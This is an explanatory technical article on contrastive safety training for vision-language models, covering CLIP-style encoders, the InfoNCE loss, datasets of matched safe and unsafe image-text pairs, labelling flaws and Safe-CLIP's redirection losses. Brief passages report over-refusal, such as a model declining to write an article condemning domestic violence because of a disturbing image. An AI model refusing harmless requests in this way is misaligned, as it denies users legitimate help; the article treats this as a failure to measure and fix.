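# Contrastive safety alignment for vision-language models: training a model to separate safe from unsafe image-text pairs

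## Vision-language models, unsafe image-text pairs and contrastive learning

Contrastive safety alignment is a family of training methods for vision-language models, which take in both images and text. These methods train a model on matched examples, one safe and one unsafe but otherwise similar, so that it learns from the difference between them. The more common way to make such a model safer is to train it to reproduce good answers. Matched examples are attractive because whether a request is dangerous can depend on a single detail, sometimes one that appears only in the image.

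"Alignment" here means making a model behave as people want. Much of the technical literature uses the same word for matching image representations to text representations. *Aligning Vision Language Models with Contrastive Learning* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues) uses it in that second sense and does not address safety.

### Encoder models and chat models

An encoder model turns images and texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers in a shared space, rather than generating answers. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its image and text encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, they trained the encoders to give the N real pairings a high cosine similarity and all other pairings a low one. Cosine similarity is the cosine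 of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The team had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption but abandoned this because it was too slow.

A trained encoder model is useful for any task that can be done by comparing embeddings. An image search embeds the query and returns the nearest pictures. A classifier embeds the names of the candidate classes and picks the one nearest to the photograph. Using this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of an older network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet test without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. Researchers call accuracy achieved without such examples zero-shot accuracy.

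A multimodal chat model answers questions about images using a language model with an image encoder attached. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes one of the simplest, LLaVA-1.5, as a direct bridge between a CLIP image encoder and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of embeddings, a small connecting network maps these into the language model's word-embedding space, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the question. More recent models keep this design. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL also consists of an encoder, a two-layer connecting network and a language model, but its developers started from a different encoder, SigLIP-2, and trained it further.

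SigLIP encoders are closely related to CLIP. They also learn to match images to texts but, as *Firebolt-VL* (2026) notes, replace CLIP's softmax loss with a sigmoid loss, which scores each pairing separately rather than relative to the others in the batch. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), versions of SigLIP2 take the top nine places. A safety fix to CLIP therefore does not automatically carry over to the newest chat models, though the same method might work on their encoders. The distinction between encoders and chat models is also becoming less clear. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) takes a multimodal chat model, removes the part that outputs words, and uses the rest as an encoder for search.

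### How an encoder's faults spread

Many systems often share one encoder. CLIP's text encoder steers the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, and its image encoder feeds LLaVA. The image-text pairs scraped from the web to train CLIP include pornography, violence and abuse, so CLIP learned to represent this content too. The most direct evidence that this affects downstream systems comes from *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023), which replaced LLaVA's image encoder with a version retrained to suppress such content and left the language model unchanged. On a set of nude and pornographic photographs, the share of LLaVA's descriptions that a classifier judged unsafe fell from 62.6% to 26.7%. Since only the encoder changed, it must have been responsible for a good part of the problem. Similar swaps reduced unsafe results in image search and image generation.

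Research on social bias has studied the same question for longer, with less clear results. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared bias in embeddings with bias in search results and found that it carries over from the embeddings to the results, though the paper acknowledges that its design does not fully establish causality. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites earlier work that traced such biases into image generation and into answers about images. These biases can also distort evaluation metrics. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) examined CLIPScore, which uses CLIP similarity to rate how well a generated image fits its prompt. On one set of photographs of medical staff, men scored 0.02 higher than women for the prompt "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would therefore score more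 than 5% higher than a balanced one.

*From Global to Local* (2025), however, trained captioning and question-answering models on top of a collection of CLIP encoders. It concluded that adapting different encoders to a frozen language model makes their representations more similar, which weakens any link between an encoder's bias and the finished model's. This is hard to reconcile with the LLaVA swap. One possible explanation is that a social bias is a slight statistical tilt that further training can remove, whereas the retrained encoder had stopped passing on whole categories of content, which later adaptation cannot restore.

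An encoder can also fail by losing information. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of plainly different images that CLIP embeds almost identically. Each pair has a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a vision-only model. If an encoder embeds a safe image and an unsafe one this similarly, the language model that receives the embeddings has little information to tell them apart. Less information may be lost in practice, because these similarities compare single summary vectors, while chat models usually take a whole grid of embeddings from the encoder.

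### Harm in the image, in the text, or only in the pair

In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) labelled the image alone, the text alone and the two together for every example in their test set. Each label can be safe, borderline or unsafe, which gives 27 combinations, of which they found 17. Some combinations cannot occur, because no image can turn a clearly unsafe text into a safe request.

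Sometimes the harm comes from the text. A question about how to make poison is unsafe whatever picture comes with it, even a harmless page from a chemistry textbook. With the same page, "What could we create with these mixtures?" deserves a helpful answer. In other cases the harm comes from the image. FigStep, a test set that *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses, puts the harmful content in the picture and pairs it with a neutral-sounding instruction.

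The third possibility, in which the text and image are harmless separately but unsafe together, is the hard one. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pair a question about planning an event with a photograph of an urban riot. Each is harmless alone, but together they amount to a request for help with organising a riot. In *Multimodal Situational Safety*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) pair the question of how to practise running with a photograph of a clean walkway, and then with one of a cliff edge. They treat safety as a property of the pair, writing it as a function S(Q, V) of the query Q and the visual context V, and stipulate that it should be hard to determine from Q alone.

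A pair can also be safer than its parts look. Wu and colleagues describe a model that refuses to write an article condemning domestic violence because the accompanying picture is disturbing. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal. Blocking every pair in which either part looks bad would cause the same error, and it would also miss the riot example, where neither part looks bad.

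In 2024, chat models did badly on image-text pairs that are unsafe only in combination. Zhou and colleagues tested eight models, and LLaVA 1.6 responded appropriately in 99.1% of the safe chat situations and 1.7% of the unsafe ones, which is roughly what a model would score by answering every question. The best of the eight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 43.5% on the unsafe ones. Palaskar and colleagues later asked models to classify pairs instead of responding to them. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, and between 20% and 55% when only the pair was. In 34% of the errors on joint classification, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly.

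That last figure suggests that a model may have the information it needs but fail to use it. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) investigated this by examining models' internal states in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. In their running example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if it shows spoiled food, while asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless. They arranged test cases in groups of four, pairing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to observe and a request to act, so that only the request to act on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the image cannot separate the two requests about the hazardous scene, and a rule that uses only the text cannot separate the two scenes, so neither can rank the unsafe case first in more than half of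 the groups. A linear classifier using the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B ranked it first in 95.8% of them.

The information is therefore present, at least for these cases, but this does not show that the model combines what it gets from the image and the text. A classifier that received separately computed states for the two, joined end to end, reached 93.0%. Classifiers fitted to one public test set ranked cases in another little better than chance. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to train the behaviour, because the training would not have to start from nothing.

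Examples whose safety depends on both the image and the text are difficult to make. In *HoliSafe*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier safety data for often overlooking harm from pairs that seem benign, and built a dataset covering five combinations of safe and unsafe images and text. An audit, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), then found that the request text alone predicts much of the safety label in HoliSafe too.

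### The contrastive loss

Training a model means adjusting it to lower a number, the loss. The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced under that name. It treats learning as a multiple-choice question: out of a set of candidates, which one belongs to this item? For an image with embedding $v_i$ and a batch of N texts with embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_N$, the loss is

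$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, u_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(v_i, u_j)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the image's own caption $u_i$, which is the positive. The other texts in the batch are the negatives. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity affects this probability. CLIP also computes the same loss from each text to all the images and averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, started $\tau$ at 0.07 and learned its value during training.

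For example, in a batch of three image-caption pairs, a photograph might have a cosine similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 to the other two. With $\tau = 0.1$, dividing by the temperature gives 3, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 30.19. The correct caption therefore gets a probability of 20.09/30.19 = 0.665, and the others get 0.245 and 0.090. The loss for this photograph is −ln 0.665 = 0.408. It would be 1.099 if all three captions were equally probable, and 0 if the correct caption had a probability of 1.

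What does training do with this? Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out the gradient, that is, how strongly the loss responds to each similarity. Writing $s_j$ for the image's similarity to text j, and $p_j$ for the probability that text j receives,

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i} = -\frac{1 - p_i}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_j} = \frac{p_j}{\tau} \quad \text{for every wrong text } j$$

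In the example, the pull towards the right caption has strength 10 × (1 − 0.665) = 3.35. The push away from the nearer wrong caption has strength 2.45, and the push away from the farther one has strength 0.90. The two pushes always add up to the pull. By the formula in *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022), the photograph's embedding therefore moves towards the right caption and away from a weighted average of the wrong ones, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 in this example.

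So the most similar wrong candidate, the "hard negative", takes most of the push, and the temperature sets how much. At $\tau$ = 1, the two wrong captions in the example would share the push almost equally, 52% to 48%. At $\tau$ = 0.01, the lowest value that CLIP's training allows, the nearer one would take more than 99.99% of it. Safety training often uses unsafe captions written to resemble safe ones. If such a caption serves as a negative, it will usually be the hardest one in the batch, so the loss will concentrate on the distinction between safe and unsafe captions. The same mechanism can also do damage, because, as Wang and Liu point out, the loss drives apart items that mean nearly the same thing. It has no information about meaning beyond which item counts as the match.

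Whether a contrastive loss separates safe from unsafe image-text pairs depends entirely on which items the designers choose as positives and which as negatives, because nothing in the formula represents harm.

### Training on answers

Chat models produce words, and developers usually train them on words. In supervised safety fine-tuning (SFT), each training example consists of an image m, a question q and a good answer y, often a refusal. The loss is the one that language models use everywhere, the negative log-probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the target answer:

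$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, q, m)$$

Ak and colleagues use the same form to train a model on image captions. In the formula, the image is only one of the inputs the prediction may depend on. If the wording of the question already reveals the danger, a model can lower this loss by refusing based on the text alone, without using the image. *VLSBench* (2024) found this problem in several popular multimodal safety tests, where simple fine-tuning on text was enough to do well.

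Contrast can come from the training data as well as from the loss. If the data contain the same question twice, with two different images and two different target answers, no model can fit both targets without using the image, even under plain SFT. An experiment that changes both the data and the loss at once therefore cannot show which change helped.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the other common method, trains the model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected answer to the same input.

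### Three meanings of "contrastive"

Papers in this field use the word for procedures that do quite different things to unsafe content, and in one case opposite things.

Some methods merge unsafe content into safe content. Safe-CLIP is the main example. It uses InfoNCE with an unsafe sentence as the anchor, the safe image of the corresponding scene as the positive, and the safe images of other scenes as negatives. This loss never pushes the unsafe sentence away from the unsafe image it describes. The method addresses what a search engine or image generator should return for an unsafe input, which is a sensible question for systems that cannot refuse and must return something.

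Other methods train a model to push safe content away from its unsafe counterpart, so that the two occupy different regions of an encoder's embedding space or of a chat model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its next word. This separation is meant to help a system recognise unsafe inputs, an ability needed by moderation tools and by chat models that should decline and explain why. Merging safe and unsafe content works against this, because an encoder that gives a violent picture the same embedding as a peaceful one discards the information needed to tell them apart.

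The third meaning concerns answers. Wu and colleagues keep the question and answer fixed, change only the image, and train the model to favour the answer more strongly with the image it suits than with the other. A helpful plan for the event should be more likely with a photograph of a street festival than with one of a riot, and the reverse should hold for a refusal. Neither image is the "bad" one, since each makes one of the two answers wrong. The training addresses whether an answer fits the request, given the image.

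These aims can conflict within a single system. If a chat model's encoder has been trained to merge unsafe images with safe ones, it might represent the riot as something close to an ordinary crowd, and the model would then be likely to help with the planning. The runner at the cliff edge is a different problem, for training that sorts images and texts one at a time. Neither the photograph nor the question is unsafe by itself, so this training would not change how the model represents either one.

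## The safe and unsafe example pairs that training needs

Contrastive safety training needs matched safe and unsafe examples, which are hard to collect. The web rarely has both versions of the same scene, and gathering real unsafe material at scale raises ethical problems. In most datasets, therefore, the safe examples, the unsafe examples, or both are artificial. The datasets differ mainly in what their safe and unsafe examples have in common, which determines what a model can learn from comparing them.

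### Quadruplets

An encoder model has to handle both unsafe images and unsafe text, so its training examples usually come in fours. To train Safe-CLIP, Poppi and colleagues built ViSU, a dataset of 165,000 quadruplets $(v, t, v^*, t^*)$. Each contains a safe image $v$, its caption $t$, and an unsafe image $v^*$ and caption $t^*$ that are meant to show the same scene. The safe pairs come from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. A language model rewrites each caption to include something from one of 20 categories of harm, such as violence, nudity or drug use, and an image generator then creates an image from the new caption.

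Only the scene is supposed to stay the same between the safe and unsafe pairs in a ViSU quadruplet. The image and the text change together, and the unsafe image is made from the unsafe caption, not from the photograph, so its layout, people and lighting can all be different. An encoder can learn from a quadruplet to treat the unsafe item like a particular piece of harmless content, but it cannot learn that a caption and its image may differ in safety, because everything generated counts as unsafe in ViSU.

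The successor dataset, ViSUv2, removes that assumption. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) labeled every generated image ($f^v$) and every generated caption ($f^t$) 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe, so a generated pair can be safe in both parts, unsafe in both, or mixed. With these labels, training can leave a safe image's embedding in place and move only the embedding of its unsafe caption. ViSUv2 has 195,000 quadruplets, 165,000 based on COCO and 30,000 on Flickr30k, a similar collection. The team uses 179,000 for training and 8,000 each for validation and testing, and no photograph appears in more than one split.

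Even separate labels for the image and text cannot describe harm that arises only from their combination. In the example of the runner at the cliff edge, the photograph and the question would both get a 0. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* writes this case as $S_tS_i \rightarrow U$ (safe text plus safe image gives an unsafe result) and uses a test set, SIUO, that consists entirely of such cases. Training data can represent them only if it labels the pair as a whole.

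### One image with two questions

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, the first public dataset for safety fine-tuning of multimodal chat models. Its training set has 1,023 safe images, each paired with a harmless question and a harmful one. Another 977 training images are harmful in themselves, such as hateful memes, and each has one question with an answer explaining what is wrong with the image. Together these give about 3,000 question-answer pairs for training, and another 1,000 images are used for testing. The images come from existing collections, and a multimodal chat model wrote the questions and answers. The dataset covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech.

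Each safe image appears with both a safe and an unsafe question, so the model has to read the question to decide whether to answer. But it can ignore the picture. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, quote an example in which a picture of a beer is paired with two questions. One asks for the brand, and the other asks for help making a fake ID to buy alcohol. The model should refuse the second request whatever the picture shows, or even without one. The harmful images do require the model to look, but they are not matched with similar safe images, so the data doesn't isolate what makes them harmful.

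Wang and colleagues tested whether the pairing mattered by training four LLaVA models on each of three altered versions of the data. They split the two questions into separate examples, deleted the harmless questions, or replaced the images with unrelated ones. Resistance to two standard sets of attacks hardly changed. The one clear exception was a model trained with unrelated images, which still complied with 38.4% of the attacks in one set. The share of harmless text questions that the models answered changed by at most six points. So the contrast between the two questions seems to contribute little, at least to these scores. However, none of these safety tests includes both a harmless and a harmful question about the same image, so they don't measure whether a model can tell the two apart, the skill that the pairs would most directly train.

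### One question with two images

The reverse arrangement keeps the question and changes the image. Researchers first used it for testing. *VSCBench* (2025) pairs the same text with similar-looking pictures, such as a toxic and a non-toxic mushroom. The walkway and cliff edge come from a test set by Zhou and colleagues with 1,960 question-image pairs, half of them safe. For its chat questions, they used COCO photographs as the safe images, asked a language model to suggest places where the same activity would be dangerous, such as swinging a baseball bat inside a shop instead of on a field, and searched the web for pictures of those places. Three researchers then checked the results by hand.

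Wu and colleagues turned this arrangement into training data. Their dataset, ContraSafe-VL, has 53,101 examples, of which 20,230 form 10,115 visual contrast pairs. Each pair has one question $q$ and two images, $m^r$ and $m^s$, with opposite labels:

$$\ell(m^r, q) = 1, \qquad \ell(m^s, q) = 0$$

Here 1 means that the whole request is unsafe, and 0 means that it is safe. One question asks how to set up "these attachments" to shoot a group of people from a distance. This is about photography if the picture shows camera lenses, but the user may be planning a killing if it shows rifle parts.

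To make the pairs, Wu and colleagues looked for questions that carry no obvious risk as text alone but become unsafe with a particular image. They then edited the image to make the request safe. They also started from safe requests and edited the image to make them unsafe. Editing an image can keep far more of the scene unchanged than finding a second picture on the web would.

The other 32,871 examples in ContraSafe-VL are unpaired. They add more kinds of questions and more scenes, but coverage is still uneven across the 12 risk categories. Violence and illegal acts together account for 59% of the unsafe examples, while intellectual property and plagiarism have only 103 examples.

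In the visual contrast pairs, a rule that uses only the text gets exactly half of the cases right, because every question appears once with each label. A rule that uses only the image could still do well, for example by refusing whenever a picture contains a weapon or a riot, but it would lead to over-refusal. On VLGuard's safe images, a text-only rule works but an image-only rule fails. Ruling out both rules requires pairing each of two images with each of two questions, as in the groups of four that Zhang and colleagues used to examine models' internal states. ContraSafe-VL partly meets this requirement, because its unpaired examples include further questions about both the original and the edited images.

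| Dataset | Held fixed | What changes | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | The scene | Image and caption together | 165,000 quadruplets | Training |
| ViSUv2 | The scene | Image and caption, each with its own label | 195,000 quadruplets | Training |
| VLGuard | The image | The question | 1,023 safe images with two questions each, 977 harmful images with one | Training |
| ContraSafe-VL | The question | The image | 10,115 pairs among 53,101 examples | Training |
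| Zhou and colleagues' test set | The question | The image | 1,960 question-image pairs | Testing |

### Loose matching

A pair isolates the difference in safety only if the rest of its content stays much the same, and in ViSU it often does not. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) cite an unsafe caption about a deadly-looking gun on a table next to a child, whose safe counterpart describes a delicious-looking bundt cake on a table next to some fruit. The rewrite kept the sentence structure but replaced nearly all of the content. An encoder trained on this pair learns to treat a gun beside a child like a cake beside fruit, although a caption about a child sitting at a table with some food would be a much closer safe match.

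Yousaf and colleagues measured how similar safe captions are to their unsafe counterparts by embedding both with another encoder, JINA-CLIP. The average cosine similarity was 0.62 in ViSU and 0.81 in NSFWCaps, a set of quadruplets they built for testing. To build NSFWCaps, they started from NoCaps, a captioning dataset with many objects that are rare or absent in COCO, and had a language model change only the safety-related details. This gave 4,500 generated image-text pairs. They removed those whose images were not flagged as unsafe by two classifiers, then kept the ones with the most similar captions in each category, leaving 1,000 quadruplets.

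The comparison favors the new rewriting method because Yousaf and colleagues selected the examples using the same similarity measure they then reported. NSFWCaps is still a cleaner test, since an encoder's failure on it is harder to blame on the examples. But filtering this strictly discards most of the examples. If ViSU lost examples at the same rate, its 165,000 quadruplets would shrink to about 37,000.

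Another approach is to choose a better-fitting harm before rewriting the caption. In ViSU, each caption was assigned a harm category at random, so a photograph of a cake could be paired with weapons. For ViSUv2, Poppi and colleagues compared each caption with a list of 578 harmful concepts and picked one of the 50 most similar at random. This should prevent the strangest combinations, though even the 50 concepts most similar to a caption about cake may not be very similar to it.

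### Wrong labels

A caption rewritten around a harmful theme may still be harmless, as may an image generated from a harmful caption. For example, a caption about fraud can lead to a picture of an ordinary office. A safe caption can also lead to an unsafe image. In ViSUv2, the concept "savage" led to a caption about a savage eating everything in the fridge, which was labelled safe, and an image labelled unsafe.

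ViSUv2 labels 52.3% of the generated pairs as unsafe in both caption and image. Another 30.5% combine an unsafe caption with a safe image, 8.4% combine a safe caption with an unsafe image, and 8.8% are safe in both. Treating everything generated as unsafe, as ViSU does, would therefore mislabel at least one part of 47.7% of the pairs, including 17.2% of all captions and 39.3% of all images. More images than captions would be mislabeled because a generator often fails to draw the harmful part of a caption, or draws it in a way that looks harmless.

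ViSU has the same fault. Poppi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge its supposedly unsafe captions, and it classed 79.1% as unsafe, while a smaller classifier put the figure at 80.9%. The ViSUv2 team later ran their own classifiers over ViSU, which flagged 77.7% of these captions and 70.8% of the images. Depending on how far the unflagged captions and images overlap, between 29% and 52% of ViSU's generated pairs have at least one part that looks harmless. Training on these pairs moves harmless content that should have stayed where it was.

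Separate labels for captions and images help only if they are correct. In ViSUv2, the language model that wrote the captions also labelled them, which is not ideal because any errors it made in judging safety while writing may recur in its labels. Two classifiers label the images, one for nudity and one for violence and other disturbing content. An image is labelled unsafe if either classifier flags it. This helps keep unsafe images out of the safe group, but it also labels more harmless images unsafe.

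To check the automatic labels, Poppi and colleagues had twenty annotators judge 1,000 generated pairs. Three people judged each caption and each image, and the majority decided. The labels agreed with the majority for 86% of the captions and 81% of the images, so both labels matched the majority's judgement in between 67% and 81% of the pairs. The error rate across the whole dataset may differ, because the team sampled the four combinations of labels equally, while over half of the dataset's pairs have an unsafe caption and an unsafe image.

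The annotators could check individual labels but not the choice of which harms to look for. The team extended the earlier list of 20 harm categories to 28 by grouping the 578 concepts into clusters and adding the eight clusters farthest from the existing categories. The cluster for one new category, "discrimination", includes homophobia and transphobia but also "LGBTQ+ individuals", a group of people rather than a harm. Captions written around this concept do not automatically count as unsafe, because a classifier labels them afterwards. But including the concept still implies that mentioning a minority can make a scene unsafe, and an encoder could learn that association. The team acknowledges that its automated notion of harm may reflect social biases and marginalise some communities.

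For ContraSafe-VL, Wu and colleagues used only models for the final labelling. Three model judges assess each request before and after the image edit, and a majority vote decides. A pair stays in the dataset only if one version is judged safe and the other unsafe. The vote protects against one judge's odd decision but not against mistakes the judges share. Shared mistakes matter more here than in a quadruplet dataset because the judges have to interpret each question using the image, which the previous section showed many models do badly.

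Restrictions on release make it harder for others to repeat such checks. Only the text of ViSU is available, and only to verified researchers who apply through a form and commit to research use. Its unsafe images are withheld altogether. ViSUv2 is planned for release under controlled access. These limits are reasonable for explicit and violent material, but they mean that two teams that both report training on ViSU may not have used the same images. Yousaf and colleagues, for example, had to generate their own. ContraSafe-VL, by contrast, is available from a public code repository.

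### Traces of how the images were made

If the safe and unsafe images come from different sources, a model can learn to tell the sources apart instead of learning what makes an image unsafe, even when the labels are correct. In ViSU, every safe image is a photograph and every unsafe image is AI-generated. Generated images often have a recognisable look, such as unusually smooth textures or badly formed hands. A model could match all of ViSU's image labels by detecting that look, without learning anything about violence or nudity.

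ViSUv2 weakens this shortcut but does not remove it. Its safe examples include generated images, but all of its photographs are safe. A model that classified every generated image as unsafe and every photograph as safe would match about 80% of the image labels. Classifying captions the same way, by whether a language model or a person wrote them, would match about 91% of the caption labels. Safe-CLIP cannot have learned only this shortcut, because it also reduced unsafe descriptions of real pornographic photographs. It is harder to tell how much the shortcut contributes to results on generated test images.

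The test set by Zhou and colleagues has a milder version of the problem, since the safe images for its chat questions come from COCO and the unsafe ones from a web search. They used the set only to test models that had not trained on it, but a model that did train on it could learn the difference between the two sources.

Image editing could make the problem worse. Suppose researchers always began with a safe picture and edited in a weapon. Every unsafe image, and no safe one, would then have traces of editing, such as blurred edges or inconsistent shadows. A model could do well on these images by refusing whenever it detected such traces, but it would fail on an unedited photograph of a weapon.

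Wu and colleagues edit images to make both safe and unsafe pairs. For some pairs, they start with an unsafe request and edit the image until the request is safe. For others, they start with a safe request and add something dangerous to the image. The model being trained therefore can't tell whether a pair is safe just from whether its image was edited. The researchers also use a model to screen out edited images with obvious flaws.

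How well this works depends on how evenly the edits are split between safe-to-unsafe and unsafe-to-safe. If 80% of the edits went from safe to unsafe, a model that treated every edited image as unsafe would be right for 80% of the pairs. With an even split, it would be right for only half. Even then, the model might use a subtler cue, because adding an object and removing one can leave different traces in the image. Wu and colleagues claim only that the method reduces the risk of such shortcuts.

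### Testing whether the image decides the label

A dataset meant to teach a model to use the image should contain requests whose safety depends on the image. Wu and colleagues tested this by having a vision-language model rate the safety of requests from 1 to 5, first from the text alone and then with the image. They counted scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe and 4 or 5 as safe. For comparison, they ran the same test on SPA-VL and SafeRLHF-V, two earlier safety datasets that pair each request with a preferred and a rejected answer.

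| Requests | Text alone | With image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 2.79 | 2.95 | +0.16 |
| SafeRLHF-V | 1.96 | 2.17 | +0.21 |
| ContraSafe-VL, safe half of each pair | 3.84 | 4.26 | +0.42 |
| ContraSafe-VL, unsafe half of each pair | 3.84 | 2.51 | −1.33 |

The two halves of ContraSafe-VL contain the same text, so they score the same on text alone. Adding the images moves their scores 1.75 points apart, to opposite sides of the boundary between safe and unsafe. In the other two datasets, the average request already scores as unsafe without the image, and adding the image changes the average by only about 0.2. A model trained on those datasets could often tell from the request alone that it should refuse.

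Some gap was to be expected, because Wu and colleagues had already used model judges to discard pairs whose halves did not get opposite labels. The questions themselves averaged 3.84, slightly below the safe range, which suggests that some of them hint at danger even without a picture. A model still can't separate the two halves of a pair by text alone, because the hint is the same in both.

The comparison with SPA-VL and SafeRLHF-V does not establish that images rarely matter in these older datasets. Their figures are averages over whole datasets, so images that make a request safer can cancel out images that make it more dangerous. Averaging the two halves of ContraSafe-VL in the same way would give a change of only −0.46, hiding most of the effect. Showing that images rarely matter would require measuring the size of each request's score change, regardless of direction, before averaging.

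## Moving unsafe embeddings to safe ones: Safe-CLIP

Most later work on safer CLIP-type encoders builds on Safe-CLIP or compares its results with Safe-CLIP's. Poppi and colleagues at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia developed the method in two steps. In 2023, they retrained only CLIP's text encoder, which processes what people type into an image search or an image generator. Their 2024 version, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision, retrains the image encoder too, so it also covers systems that take in pictures, such as LLaVA.

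Training a new encoder on cleaner data is an alternative, but filtering didn't help much in the case Poppi and colleagues tested. Their test used an encoder trained on DataComp-1B after a filter had removed explicit content. Given unsafe captions as search queries, this encoder returned an unsafe image 50% to 64% of the time, depending on the image collection, compared with 48% to 57% for ordinary CLIP.

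One could also leave the encoder unchanged and check the output with a classifier. Poppi and colleagues object that a user can disable this check by editing the code, but anyone who runs an image generator on their own computer can also replace Safe-CLIP with the original CLIP, which is public. Safe-CLIP's advantage over a classifier is greater for a company that runs the system on its own servers and wants the protection built in.

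### The goal

Suppose a function $c$ could remove everything inappropriate from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the text encoder in training and $\mathcal{T}_0$ the frozen copy, which is the original encoder left as it was. For an unsafe caption $t^*$, Poppi and colleagues want

$$\mathcal{T}(t^*) \approx \mathcal{T}(c(t^*)) \approx \mathcal{T}_0(c(t^*))$$

where ≈ means a high cosine similarity. The new encoder should place the unsafe caption where it places the cleaned caption, and it should place the cleaned caption where the original CLIP did. They set the same goal for the image encoder $\mathcal{V}$ and its frozen copy $\mathcal{V}_0$.

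Nobody has such a function, but the training data make it unnecessary. A language model wrote each unsafe caption in ViSU by rewriting a harmless one, so the harmless original can be used in place of $c(t^*)$. It is a poor substitute where the two captions are loosely matched.

### Redirection and preservation

Training has to move the embeddings of unsafe content and keep those of safe content in place. Poppi and colleagues use two losses for each purpose. One compares a caption with images or an image with captions, and the other compares a caption with a caption or an image with an image.

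Cross-modal redirection moves an unsafe caption towards the safe image of the same quadruplet. It is the InfoNCE loss with an unusual choice of positive. For a batch of N quadruplets $(v_i, t_i, v_i^*, t_i^*)$, let $s_{ij} = \cos(\mathcal{T}(t_i^*), \mathcal{V}_0(v_j))$ be the similarity between unsafe caption i and safe image j. The main term of the loss is then

$$L_{\text{redir}}^{\text{cross}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

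The negatives are the safe images of the other quadruplets in the batch. The full loss has three more terms. One compares each safe image with the unsafe captions, and the other two compare unsafe images with safe captions, once in each direction.

Same-modality redirection moves an unsafe caption towards its safe caption, and an unsafe image towards its safe image:

$$L_{\text{redir}}^{\text{same}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\cos(\mathcal{T}(t_i^*), \mathcal{T}_0(t_i)) + \cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i^*), \mathcal{V}_0(v_i))\right]$$

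The cosine loss has no negatives. It pulls an unsafe caption toward a specific point in the embedding space, which InfoNCE does not do because it depends only on differences between similarities. If the caption's similarity to every image in the batch fell by 0.1, the cross-modal loss would stay the same.

With redirection alone, the encoder would also change how it represents harmless content, because the same weights process both. Same-modality preservation therefore ties each safe item to its own original embedding:

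$$L_{\text{pres}}^{\text{same}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\cos(\mathcal{T}(t_i), \mathcal{T}_0(t_i)) + \cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i), \mathcal{V}_0(v_i))\right]$$

Cross-modal preservation is close to CLIP's ordinary training. It keeps safe captions matched to their own images. With $g_{ij} = \cos(\mathcal{T}(t_i), \mathcal{V}_0(v_j))$ as the similarity between safe caption i and safe image j, its main term is

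$$L_{\text{pres}}^{\text{cross}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{g_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{g_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Again, three more terms cover the other directions. The total loss is a weighted sum of all four. Poppi and colleagues do not give the weights or the temperature in the paper, though their code is public.

Safe-CLIP fine-tunes CLIP with low-rank adaptation, which keeps CLIP's weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each one. Each batch holds 128 quadruplets, so each unsafe caption has 127 negatives, compared with 32,767 in CLIP's original training.

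### Why one side is always frozen

Each similarity in these losses is between an embedding from an encoder in training and one from a frozen copy. When training brings an unsafe caption and a safe image together, the image's embedding is frozen, so only the caption's can move. If both could move, training could shift the embedding of a picnic photograph towards that of a description of a fight, which would make the encoder worse at representing picnics.

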